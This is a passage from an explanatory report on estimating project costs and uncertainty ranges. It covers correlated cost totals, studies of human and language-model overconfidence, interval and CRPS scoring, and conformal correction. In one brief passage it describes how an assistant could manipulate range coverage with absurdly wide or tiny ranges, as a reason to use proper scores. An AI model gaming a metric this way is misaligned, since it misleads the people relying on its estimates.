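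If the costs move together perfectly, low costs in some parts never offset high costs in others. All ten parts reach their P90s at the same time, so the P90 of the total is the sum of their P90s, 125.6.

Costs in real projects are usually partly correlated. The hospitals in the group share a supplier, a project manager and a labour market, so a problem with any of these raises several costs together. But a flooded server room in one hospital doesn't make staff training more expensive in another. The table shows the P90 of the total cost for different correlations between each pair of costs, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

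| Correlation between each pair | P90 of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 108.1 |
| 0.1 | 111.2 |
| 0.3 | 115.6 |
| 0.5 | 119.0 |
| 1 | 125.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to spot in practice, raises the P90's margin above the average from 8.1 to 11.2, because ten parts make 45 pairs and the small correlations add up. Costs can also offset each other, as when more spending on testing reduces spending on repairs. The P90 could then be lower than 108.1, but shared causes are probably more common in most projects.

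The Society of Petroleum Engineers calls the gap between the two answers the portfolio effect. It warns that ignoring the dependence between oil reservoirs makes the low estimate of the total too high and the high estimate too low. For public reports, however, it recommends simple addition above the level of a field or project, and cautions that the total of proved reserves may be very conservative. Nobody then has to defend a guess about how closely dozens of oil fields are connected, but the chance that the company's reserves reach the proved total is no longer the 90% that the label implies.

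Adding P50s can cause the opposite error. Suppose ten independent projects all run late, each with the hospital project's cost range. Their P50s add up to £11m, but their average costs add up to about £15m, and the P50 of the total is roughly £14m because a few very expensive delays pull the total up. An £11m budget would cover the total less than one time in five. An assistant that filled in a "total" row by summing each column would make the P90 too high and the P50 too low. It should run a simulation instead, and state beside the result what it assumed about how the costs move together.

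### How often people's ranges hold the answer

This arithmetic assumes the original ranges are sound, but for about fifty years researchers have found that most people's ranges are much too narrow.

*The Difficulty of Assessing Uncertainty* (Capen, 1976) reported experiments in which petroleum engineers gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On average, the ranges contained it 32% of the time, according to *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering* (Alarfaj, 2018). People whom Capen had warned about the problem did only slightly better.

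More recent results are similar. In *Biases and their value-destroying impacts*, Begg (2025) describes 1,123 people who took courses for the oil, gas and mining industries. They gave 80% ranges for ten quantities, a mixture of general knowledge and facts about their own companies. Only 30% to 40% of the ranges contained the true value.

An engineer with months to study an oil field, and a team and a computer model to help, might do much better than people answering quiz questions. Bratvold and colleagues could check this because oil companies in Norway must give the regulator a production forecast, with a range, when they decide to develop a field. The researchers got access to these confidential forecasts for fields approved between 1995 and 2017. Of 56 fields with usable production data, 32 had forecasts complete enough to compare the ranges with actual production over the first four years.

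| Actual production | Expected from sound forecasts | Norwegian fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% |
| Inside the 80% range | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high estimate | 10% | 10% |
| Below the middle estimate | 50% | 84% |

The misses were very one-sided. About the right number of fields beat the high estimate, but the low estimate was far too high, and about 30% of the fields produced less than half of their average forecast. The forecasters were optimistic as well as overconfident. These figures leave out the effect of late starts, which averaged 202 days, because Bratvold and colleagues moved each forecast to the year when production actually began.

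The 31% may exaggerate the overconfidence. The researchers calculated four-year ranges by adding the variances (squared standard deviations) of the yearly forecasts, which treats the years as independent. But a field that produces less than forecast in its first year will probably do so again in its second, so the four-year ranges should have been up to twice as wide. Some of the early forecasts may also not have been meant as 80% ranges, since the regulator's guidelines didn't yet specify the percentages. Neither problem explains why 84% of the fields fell short of the middle estimate, though, and the results changed little over periods of two to seven years.

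The forecasts did not improve over the 22 years, although probabilistic methods became much more common. Begg reports that the outcome fell within the forecast range in 26% to 50% of about 500 Norwegian forecasts up to 2021. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, a follow-up study of 71 oil fields, tested whether characteristics such as size, reservoir complexity and oil price might predict the bias, and found that they did not explain it.

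People who estimate software projects have the same problem. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken compared estimated effort ranges with actual effort. In 195 activities from student projects, ranges that should have contained 90% of the outcomes contained 62%. Students are a poor stand-in for experienced project managers, but expertise doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment with IT professionals and university students, the professionals' ranges were centred closer to the true values but narrower, so they missed about as often as the students' ranges.

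This happens partly because employers tend to reward narrow ranges. Begg describes managers who respond to a wide one with "what are we paying you for?", and JPT adds that people who want to win a bid or get a project approved have reason to be optimistic. Bratvold and colleagues found some evidence of deliberate optimism in the Norwegian data, where forecasts tended to be more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when projects were harder to justify. This evidence is weak, because two smooth curves over about twenty years can easily match by chance.

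Ranges that are too narrow can be expensive even when the middle value is right. In an example by Begg, planners design an oil project using ranges they believe are 80% ranges but that cover only 50% of the possibilities. They expect the project to be worth $246m. With the correct ranges, the same plan has an expected value of −$10m, because the planners have built for a field whose size was much less certain than they thought.

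### What training and feedback did

Lectures on bias help people give better ranges, but not nearly enough. Welsh, Begg and Bratvold (2007), in *Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments*, asked 51 final-year petroleum engineering students for 80% ranges on ten facts about the oil industry. Eight of the ten ranges should have contained the true value, but on average only 2.6 did. After three hours of lectures on biases and how to avoid them, the average rose to 4.7, slightly better than the 4.2 that an industry group had scored on the same questions. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

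The lecturers recommended making every range wider, thinking of reasons why the answer might lie outside the range, and starting with a best guess. Most industry courses teach that starting with a best guess makes people's ranges narrower, but Welsh and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made them wider.

Feedback on people's own results also helps, but the improvement may not carry over to another subject. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested 54 current and recent students from a petroleum school. After a general knowledge test, 25 of them received a report on how often their 80% ranges had contained the answer, with advice on doing better. Their coverage rose from 42% to 59% on a second general knowledge test, but was only about 50% on petroleum questions, the same as for participants who had received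 no report. Most of the participants had already taken a course that covered the problem, so the effects of such lessons may not last long.

Longer practice brings people's ranges closer to their stated confidence. In one experiment, software professionals estimated thirty tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their 90% ranges contained 64% of the outcomes for the first ten tasks and 81% for the last ten. Few project managers complete thirty projects in a career, let alone learn each result before estimating the next.

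An organisation can also correct the ranges itself, using a method Capen suggested. If past P10 to P90 ranges have held only 40% of outcomes, with the misses evenly divided between the two sides, they were really P30 to P70 ranges. The organisation can relabel the next range as P30 to P70 and widen it to cover 80% of likely outcomes. On a normal curve, this makes the range about 2.4 times as wide, so "80 to 120 days" becomes roughly 51 to 149 days.

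The method needs a record of which side the misses fell on. Stretching the Norwegian forecasts equally in both directions would have made the high estimates, which were about right, inaccurate and left the middle ones too high. In Alarfaj's simulations of oil companies choosing between projects, ranges that were too wide did as much damage as ranges that were too narrow, but even a small number of past forecasts was enough to detect a moderate or severe bias.

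The same correction could work for an assistant's ranges, provided that somebody keeps the record and starts a new one when the model changes.

### Budgeting at a percentile

Once an organisation has a range, it has to approve a single amount. Some fund projects at the P50, which should be enough half the time, and others at the P80, which should be enough four times in five. In the example with ten independent costs, the P50 of the total is 100 and the P80 is 105.3. With a correlation of 0.3 between the costs, the P80 rises to 110.2.

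The oil industry uses different percentiles for different purposes. Under the Society of Petroleum Engineers' rules, companies typically use the P50 production forecast to judge whether a project is worthwhile, because they consider it the most realistic. Lenders may require the low estimate, which is reasonable because they gain nothing if the field produces more than expected but may lose money if it produces less. The rules don't allow a company to justify a project on the high estimate alone.

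The reserve a project needs also depends on where the organisation holds it. If each of the ten parts in the example gets its own P80 budget, the budgets add up to 116.8. With independent costs, the chance that the whole project needs more than that is only about 0.4%. A manager who keeps the reserve in one place can reach P80 for the whole project with a total budget of 105.3, but then has to refuse some requests for extra money for individual parts.

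For a risk that may not happen, "P80" is ambiguous unless the entry makes clear whether the figure assumes the risk happens. If the hospital project is late, the P80 of the extra cost is about £2.1m. If we include the 70% chance of no delay, the P80 falls to about £0.8m and the P50 is zero. When a finance director asks for "the P80 reserve", an assistant could reasonably give either amount, so it should write "£0.8m, enough in 80% of all cases" or "£2.1m, enough in 80% of cases if the project is late".

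The chosen percentile is also only as reliable as the range it comes from. A lender who relied on the low estimates for the Norwegian fields would have expected about one field in ten to produce less than its low estimate over its first four years, but about six in ten did. A board could check how many of its past projects stayed within their P80 before deciding whether to fund new ones at the P50 or the P80.

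## How often the truth falls inside a language model's range

When an assistant writes "£0.4m to £3.0m (80% range)" in the hospital's register, the range may be too narrow, as most people's ranges are. Coverage measures how often the actual cost falls inside the range, but an assistant can manipulate it without knowing anything about the projects. Giving every cost as £0 to £1bn would produce 100% coverage. Giving that range for eight out of ten projects and £1 to £2 for the other two would produce exactly 80%.

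### A score that counts the width

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, penalises a range both for being wide and for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside it, ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end.

The hospital's range is £2.6m wide. If the project is late and the extra cost is £2.0m, the range scores 2.6. If the extra cost is £4.0m, which is £1.0m above the top of the range, the score is 2.6 + 10 × 1.0 = 12.6.

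With a multiplier of ten, an assistant gets the best expected score by stating the P10 and P90 it believes, just as the Brier score rewards an honest probability. Raising the top of the range by £0.1m always adds 0.1 to the score, but subtracts 1.0 whenever the actual cost is above the new top. These effects balance when the cost has a 10% chance of exceeding the top, so the best top is the P90. The same argument puts the bottom at the P10. In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the share of outcomes the range is expected to miss, so it is 20 for a 90% range and 200 for a 99% range.

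The table shows what three ranges would score on average if the cost followed the lognormal curve from the earlier example.

| Range for the extra cost | Outcomes inside | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| £0.7m to £1.8m | 45% | 5.4 |
| £0.4m to £3.0m | 80% | 4.4 |
| £0.1m to £10m | over 99% | 10.0 |

The score has the same units as the quantity, so the score for one motorway would outweigh the scores for a hundred office moves in a simple average. Researchers usually avoid this by scoring the logarithms of the figures or by dividing each score by the usual variation in that quantity.

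### Asking for 99% and getting 65%

In *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested three small models on a set of questions called FermiEval. The questions come from a school science competition and ask only for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models had to give the lowest and highest plausible powers of ten. Their 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

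Asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased how often the ranges contained the true value, as with Jørgensen's software professionals. When asked for 90% ranges, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave ranges that contained the true value 63% of the time. The figure was 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

The set-up may have contributed to this. The ends of each range had to be whole powers of ten, so a range could not be widened by less than a factor of ten. The models also had little room to work through a question before answering, and all three are far behind current models.

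Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call a perception tunnel. Suppose a model's full distribution over possible values is reasonable, but each answer uses only a slice of it, containing perhaps 65% of the probability, as if that slice were the whole. A 99% range then covers 99% of the slice, or about 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% range covers about 59%. Coverage can't exceed 65%, whatever confidence level the user asks for.

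This is a hypothesis, because the researchers assumed the slice and worked out its consequences but did not observe it inside a model. Their results roughly fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that models learned from human writing to give ranges of a plausible-looking width, whatever confidence level they are labelled with.

### A thousand questions from the news

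*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) was a harder test of better models. Eleven models answered 1,000 questions based on news from September 2025 to January 2026, such as how large the world's silver shortage would be in 2025. They could search about 320,000 earlier articles and had to give 90% ranges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true answer, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%.

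Some of the questions didn't require forecasting. Of the paper's three examples, one is about a climate finance pledge that governments had agreed in November 2024, and another is about the death toll of a plane crash in June 2025. A model could recall or look up both answers, so coverage was probably lower for quantities that were still unknown.

Coverage was lower for larger answers. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers over 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Large totals may be harder to forecast than small counts, so writing a cost as £1.1m instead of £1,100,000 might not improve coverage.

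Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same developer, but GPT-5.4 was only 0.7 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.1. That difference is well within chance for 1,000 questions, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly because its ranges were wide and still missed 32% of the outcomes.

All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. A decision owner can therefore reasonably treat an unusually wide range as a sign of a harder question, even when its confidence label is wrong.

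### Search, longer reasoning and clearer requests

Qin and Andriushchenko found that search mainly helped the weaker open models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search than with only a short background note. Coverage was also lower on questions where a model searched five times (65%) than on questions where it searched once (86%), probably because models search more when a question is hard.

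In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with 95% ranges. The results were less favourable, with the ranges containing the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In a small trial, web search more than doubled the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and increased that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%.

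The prompt wording may explain part of that very low coverage. A sample prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", and a model that interpreted the term in its statistical sense would give a very narrow range, as if estimating from a survey of thousands of people. An assistant's instructions should instead ask for the P10 and P90 of the outcome and define both terms.

The two studies also disagree about reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works on a question before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko found that raising it from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort produced wider ranges overall but no significant improvement in coverage. Their questions came with no evidence, whereas Qin and Andriushchenko supplied background notes in this part of their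 test. Longer reasoning may therefore help only when a model has information to reason from.

Stating the percentage in the request is an easier improvement. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the words "90%" from their request, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Both models' interval scores became more than 50% worse. A stated percentage also gives a target for judging whether ranges are too narrow. The simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi* gave "plausibility ranges" with no such target, so we can't tell whether they were too narrow, even though we know they contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

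Models' 95% ranges fell further short of their stated coverage than their 80% ranges did, which is a reason to prefer the P10 and P90 to more extreme values.

An organisation can also fix the range and ask the model for the probability that the truth falls inside it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. Each model then gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the actual probability from American life tables. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave 53.5% on average, and the actual probability was 54.2%. The other six gave 66.5% on average, and the actual probability was 52.8%.

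The models were overconfident on the narrowest ranges, which the averages don't show. As a group, they stated a 34% chance that a guess was within one year, and the real chance was about 10%. Lifespans are also among the best-documented quantities. Still, this form of question suits a decision owner with a tolerance, such as a delay cost of no more than £2m.

### Better ranges in late 2026

Two tests from November 2026 include much stronger models, and their results are considerably better.

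Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models read researchers' registered plans for economic experiments and forecast the results, including a P10 and a P90. A typical question was how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. There were 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model was tested only on papers released after its training data ended. For five of the six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the P10 to P90 range, which should contain 80% of the results, contained between 74.7% and 82.9%. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly overconfident.

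The models achieved this coverage with useful estimates and ranges. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about a third smaller than that of a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers, and wider ranges generally came with larger errors. But the newest model's results come from only 21 papers, so its true coverage could be several percentage points higher or lower. It also worked from registered plans, which describe the treatment, participants and measurements in detail, and few risk register entries come with anything comparable.

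Newer models can't account for all of the improvement over the April results, because one model that took both tests also did much better on Vivalt's questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was 16 points short of the 90% target in April, but at most 5 points short of Vivalt's 80% target. Some of the improvement probably comes from the fuller descriptions, the easier target and Vivalt's instruction to allow for chance variation in the results. GPT-5.1, the only other model that took both tests, was about 15 points short of the target each time.

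The other test, *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), is closer to the work of a risk team. It simulated the customer contact centres of 14 fictional banks and asked ten models to forecast the effects of changes such as cutting staff or introducing an AI voice agent. The models gave 80% ranges for the effects on waiting times, abandoned calls, costs and other measures. Coverage was 80% to 100% for the leading models, so their ranges were, if anything, a little too wide. For two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, coverage was often between 11% and 50%.

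Both smaller models were recent, so an organisation can't assume that a late-2026 assistant gives sound ranges, especially one chosen for its price. Even the leading models all expected the voice agent to cause about five times as many extra repeat calls as it did in the simulation.

A simulation contains only the uncertainties its designers thought of, so Siddiqui and Perera also tested models on 33 real changes at organisations, with names and figures disguised. Models with better coverage in the simulation tended to have better coverage on the real changes too (rank correlation 0.78). A model's tendency to give narrow or wide ranges seems to carry over, at least partly, from one kind of task to another. A public test is therefore some help in choosing an assistant, but a firm can't use it to work out how far to widen that assistant's ranges.

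### Widening ranges by past misses

A firm with its own record of ranges and outcomes can correct new ranges using conformal prediction, which widens them according to how badly past ones missed. This serves the same purpose as Capen's relabelling of past ranges, but doesn't assume a bell-shaped curve. Suppose the firm has 80% ranges for 40 past costs and knows each final cost.

1. For each past case, find the factor by which both ends of the range would have had to stretch to just reach the outcome. If the range was £1m to £2m and the cost was £3m, the factor is 1.5. If the cost was £1.6m, the factor is 0.8, because the range could have been narrower.
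2. Sort the 40 factors from smallest to largest.
3. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by 0.8 and round up. Here, 41 × 0.8 is 32.8, so take the 33rd factor.
4. Divide the lower end of each new range by that factor, and multiply the upper end by it.

If the 33rd factor is 1.5, the hospital's range of £0.4m to £3.0m becomes roughly £0.27m to £4.5m.

The method works because, if the new case is like the old ones, its own factor is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the ranking. The widened range contains the outcome if that place is one of the first 33, which has a probability of 33/41, or just over 80%. This holds whatever the shape of the cost curve and however the assistant produced its ranges. However, a bad assistant's ranges will need a large factor, and may then be too wide to be useful.

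Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to calculate the correction and tested it on another 500. Coverage rose almost to the stated level for all three models. The average interval score improved by 25% for the 90% ranges and by 59% for the 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

Hobor and colleagues also brought most of their models' ranges close to 95% coverage, but only by making them much wider. They say the ranges had to be two to five times as wide. Their formula implies four to ten times, because it extends each side of the estimate by two to five times the full width of the original range. Even when the multiplier is two, a salary range of £30,000 to £40,000 becomes £15,000 to £55,000. That range may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it would hardly help anyone set a salary.

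They recommend at least 15 past cases for each model and subject, but a 95% range needs at least 19. With 15 cases, the third step requires the 16th factor, which doesn't exist. An 80% range needs only four cases in principle, though a correction based on four would be very erratic.

### Repairs that need no past outcomes

Many organisations have no record at all, and two other repairs work without one.

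A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single whole number, those probabilities form a rough distribution over the possible answers. Epstein and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens, scaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, and collected the most likely numbers until their combined probability reached the target. GPT-4o mini's coverage rose from 63% to 85% for the 90% ranges and from 64% to 90% for the 99% ranges. The interval score improved at 99% but got worse at 90%, where the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

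This repair has limited use in an office. It worked for only one of the three models, because the developers of the other two didn't give users enough of the probabilities. A cost such as £1,130,000 also takes several tokens, and the first contains only part of the number. If a model reasons at length before answering, the probabilities may reflect the reasoning it happened to follow more than its uncertainty about the question.

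The other repair, which follows from the perception tunnel, is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations and pool the ranges. This can work if the model considers a different slice of the possibilities each time. A pooled 80% range runs from the 10th percentile of the lower ends to the 90th percentile of the upper ends.

Suppose again that each slice contains 65% of the probability. The lower ends of the model's ranges will then be spread evenly between the true P6.5 and the true P41.5. The 10th percentile of these lower ends is a tenth of the way from P6.5 to P41.5, which is exactly the true P10. Averaging the lower ends instead would give around the true P24, so the pooled range would still be too narrow.

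Epstein and colleagues proved this only under their own hypothesis and did not test it on a model. Pooling also can't help much if the answers barely change. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts moved by about a fifth of its typical error, so pooling them would have added little width. GPT-5.1, the overconfident model, was also the least consistent. The tunnel hypothesis would predict this, but one model is very weak support. Pooling is probably worth trying only with an assistant whose ranges change noticeably when a request is repeated.

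### Forty resolved risks in a changing business

For a firm with a record of past cases, conformal prediction is the most promising of these repairs, but it requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A firm's risks often don't meet this condition, although quiz questions easily do.

If the typical risk has a 30% chance of happening, a firm needs about 130 register entries to collect 40 costs, because a risk that never happens has no cost to compare with the range.

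Even in a business that never changes, a correction based on 40 cases is rough, because a different 40 would have produced a different 33rd factor. The corrected ranges will have 80% coverage on average across many such firms, but a particular firm's coverage could easily be anywhere between 70% and 90%. The 80% is also an average over all types of risk. The ranges might contain 95% of supplier costs and only 55% of software costs, and with ten cases of each type the firm could hardly detect the difference.

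Now suppose the firm has switched from hourly to fixed-price contracts and bought a competitor abroad. The firm now pays for overruns that its clients used to cover, so the old factors are a poor guide to the new costs. The proof no longer applies, and nobody could tell that from the calculation.

The firm can check for this by putting the 40 cases in date order, calculating the correction from the oldest 30, and applying it to the newest ten. If nothing has changed, about eight of the ten costs should fall inside their widened ranges, and there is only about a one in twenty chance that five or fewer will. A result that low is a good reason to distrust the older cases. However, the check would miss a drop in coverage to 65% about three times in four.

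Open risks can also differ from resolved ones even when the business hasn't changed. Small, simple problems tend to close first, so the record of resolved risks may contain few of the long disputes that produce the largest overruns. Managers also act on the ranges they read. If the hospital group hires a second testing team because of a P90 of £3.0m, the eventual cost is weaker evidence of whether the original range was right.

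Replacing the assistant's model also violates the condition. A correction based on GPT-5.1's ranges would probably make GPT-6 Astra's too wide. The firm can still use its past estimates by giving the new model the documents that existed when each one was made and asking it for a new range. This works only if the outcomes are in neither the documents nor the model's training data. When Siddiqui and Perera checked their real cases for this problem, at least one model recognised the source of 37 of the 38 candidates. A private firm's internal costs are much less likely to be in the training data.

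If the business has changed, the firm can discard the older cases, but then it has very few left. Multiplying the width of its ranges by a fixed number may work just as well as conformal prediction. *TEMPER* (September 2026) studied a forecasting system that isn't a language model, whose 90% ranges initially contained 54% of outcomes. Doubling their width raised coverage to 92%, while conformal prediction produced wider ranges than doubling did, with 83% coverage and a worse interval score. The test had only 24 forecasts, so the difference in coverage was two forecasts, and doubling was one of several multipliers the researchers tried. This evidence is too weak to justify doubling every range, but a simple multiplier is a sensible stopgap for a firm with ten relevant cases.

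Another option is to keep adjusting the correction as results arrive. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does this and reports much better calibration without a loss of accuracy. For 80% ranges, a simple rule is to widen the next range by four steps after a miss and narrow it by one step after a hit. The steps cancel out when four outcomes in five fall inside, so coverage moves towards 80% over time even if conditions change. A weather service can check its forecasts every day, but a firm that resolves ten risks a year might need several years to adjust, and the business could change again in the meantime.

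A firm with 40 comparable costs may not need the assistant's range, because it could take the P10 and P90 straight from those costs. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested six models that are now old, and most did no better than an estimate based on just five real examples. Current models should do better, particularly if they can read the project's files. To compare the two methods, the firm can calculate the interval score of both sets of ranges on its next dozen resolved risks, although so few cases will reveal only a large difference.

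## From three numbers to a whole distribution

A finance team that wants to know how much money to hold against all its risks together usually runs a simulation. The software draws a cost for each risk, adds the costs up, and repeats this thousands of times. It needs a probability for every possible cost, but the hospital's register entry gives only a P10, a P50 and a P90. Increasingly, an assistant will have to supply the rest of the distribution.

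### Fitting a curve

The usual method is to choose a family of curves and find the one that passes through the three values. A lognormal curve suits many costs because they can't fall below zero and occasionally run very high. It needs only a median, here the P50 of £1.1m, and a spread parameter. The P90 of a lognormal curve is the median multiplied by e^(1.28 × spread), so for the hospital project:

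spread = ln(3.0 ÷ 1.1) ÷ 1.28 = 0.78

The same calculation with the P10 gives a spread of 0.79, so one lognormal curve fits all three values well. If the P10 had been £0.9m, the two spreads would have been far apart and the lognormal would have been the wrong family. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(spread² ÷ 2), or about £1.5m. The P80 is the median multiplied by e^(0.84 × spread), or about £2.1m.

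The choice of curve family also affects the results. Project managers often use a PERT curve, which has a lowest and a highest possible value. The most lopsided PERT curve that matches the hospital's P10 and P90 has a P50 of £1.2m, so it would look almost the same in the register. But its P99 is £4.7m, compared with £6.8m on the lognormal curve, and it rules out any cost above £7.7m. Nobody at the hospital group estimated a P99, so whoever picked the curve set it, probably without noticing.

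### Two P90s for one risk

The lognormal curve describes the extra cost if the project is late. A simulation also has to include the 70% chance that it is on time, which takes three steps.

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.3, the project is on time and the extra cost is zero.
2. Otherwise, draw a cost from the lognormal curve.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 9,000th value is the overall P90.

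The overall P90 also follows from simple arithmetic. For the overall chance of a higher cost to be 10%, a third of the late projects must cost more, because a third of 30% is 10%. The overall P90 is therefore the P67 of the lognormal curve, about £1.5m. (It matches the mean cost of a late project only by coincidence.)

| | If the project is late | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | £1.5m | £0.45m |
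| P50 | £1.1m | £0 |
| P80 | £2.1m | £0.8m |
| P90 | £3.0m | £1.5m |
| P95 | £4.0m | £2.3m |

Both columns are correct, so the entry needs a label showing which one it uses. A simulation using the "if late" curve in every run would overstate the average cost more than threefold. The overall percentiles aren't suitable for curve fitting, because no lognormal curve passes through £0, £0 and £1.5m.

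Language models do confuse the two. *Scalable Delphi* had panels of five simulated experts repeat a published study of ransomware. Their data sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted the average payment among those who pay, and the human experts had answered on that basis. In each of two panels, one on GPT-5.1 and one on Claude Opus 4.1, four of the five simulated experts started instead from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

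In the Opus panel, this multiplication appeared only in the models' reasoning traces, so someone reading the written explanations would have missed it. The discussion round made things worse. After the panel saw a summary in which one expert was far above the others, that expert, the only one that had read the question correctly, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. When the researchers reworded the question with a clause saying that the amount was conditional on payment, all ten experts' initial estimates were within 6% of $550,000.

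### Scoring a whole distribution

The interval score grades a range, but a simulation uses the whole curve. The usual score for a curve is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Take any threshold, such as £2m. The curve gives a chance that the cost will be at or below £2m, and the actual cost either is or isn't, so this forecast has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

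CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the stated chance that the outcome is at or below x, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the outcome.

*Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use with simulated values:

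CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the distribution. The first part is the average distance between the simulated costs and the actual one. The second part reduces the penalty as the spread grows, so a forecaster who admits to being unsure loses less for a miss. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper score. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is just the distance from the outcome, as *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) points out.

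If the hospital project is late and costs an extra £2.0m, the lognormal curve scores about £0.5m and the bare forecast of "£1.1m" scores £0.9m. If the curve is right, its score will average about £0.63m over many such projects, compared with £0.85m for the bare forecast.

An organisation that recorded only three percentiles can approximate the CRPS by averaging the quantile scores in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. Each score is the distance between the outcome and the percentile, multiplied by a weight. If the outcome is above the percentile, the weight is twice the percentile's level (0.2 for a P10, 1.8 for a P90). If the outcome is below it, the weight is 2 minus that figure. For an outcome of £2.0m, the hospital's P10, P50 and P90 score £0.32m, £0.90m and £0.20m. Their average, £0.47m, is close to the full CRPS.

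The CRPS is barely affected by errors in the far tail, though. Suppose a curve is wrong by one percentage point across a £5m stretch of very high costs. On average this adds 0.01² × £5m, or £500, to its score. So an assistant could have an excellent CRPS record and still give a P99 that is badly wrong.

### Asking a model for the curve

The most direct way to get a distribution is to ask the model to choose a family of curves and state its parameters. *OpenEstimate* did this for statistics about salaries, health and company finance, and the models chose normal, beta or lognormal curves. (A beta curve describes quantities between 0 and 1, such as proportions.) On company finance, OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the better models tested, matched an estimate from five real examples, as measured by CRPS. It was 17% worse than such an estimate on health and 2.4 times as bad on salaries.

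Its curves were more useful when combined with data. Statisticians call a distribution stated before seeing the data a prior, and they update it with a standard formula as data arrive. Estimates that started from o4-mini's prior and added 5 to 30 real examples beat estimates from the same examples alone in 50% to 82% of comparisons.

Most people find a distribution's parameters hard to check. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model turned written beliefs about a coin into beta distributions. For someone who was "quite confident" that the coin was about fair, it chose a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5. Its 80% range is about 30% to 70%, which many people would call fairly unsure. The person who held the belief could have spotted this mismatch at once from the range, but probably not from the parameters. An assistant that proposes a distribution should also report its P10, P50 and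 P90.

Models' confidence also seems to be a poor guide to their accuracy. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) had three popular models suggest a cautious set of priors and a more confident one. The confident set was often further from what the data showed.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran a more demanding test with regression, the standard method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome such as a house price. A model estimated each factor's effect, with a margin of uncertainty, and the researchers combined these estimates, called priors, with a small number of real cases. They used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended, so that it couldn't have memorised the answers.

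With 20 sales to learn from, the model's priors reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best method that used no language model. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. On 18 other datasets, each with 20 cases, the priors clearly improved predictions on six, by up to 7.4%, and made them 9% to 57% worse on four, although two of those four were artificial datasets with misleading descriptions. The stated uncertainty was the least reliable part, since the models' 95% ranges contained from 10% to 100% of the true effects.

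This suggests that a model's prior can help or hurt a firm most when it has only ten or twenty past delays, because that is too little data to correct a bad prior. Zou and Liu's safer option mixes the model's prior with a vague one and uses the data to set the weight of each. In their tests on outside datasets, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best available choice. A firm with a hundred comparable delays probably doesn't need the model's prior.

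### Asking the same question many times

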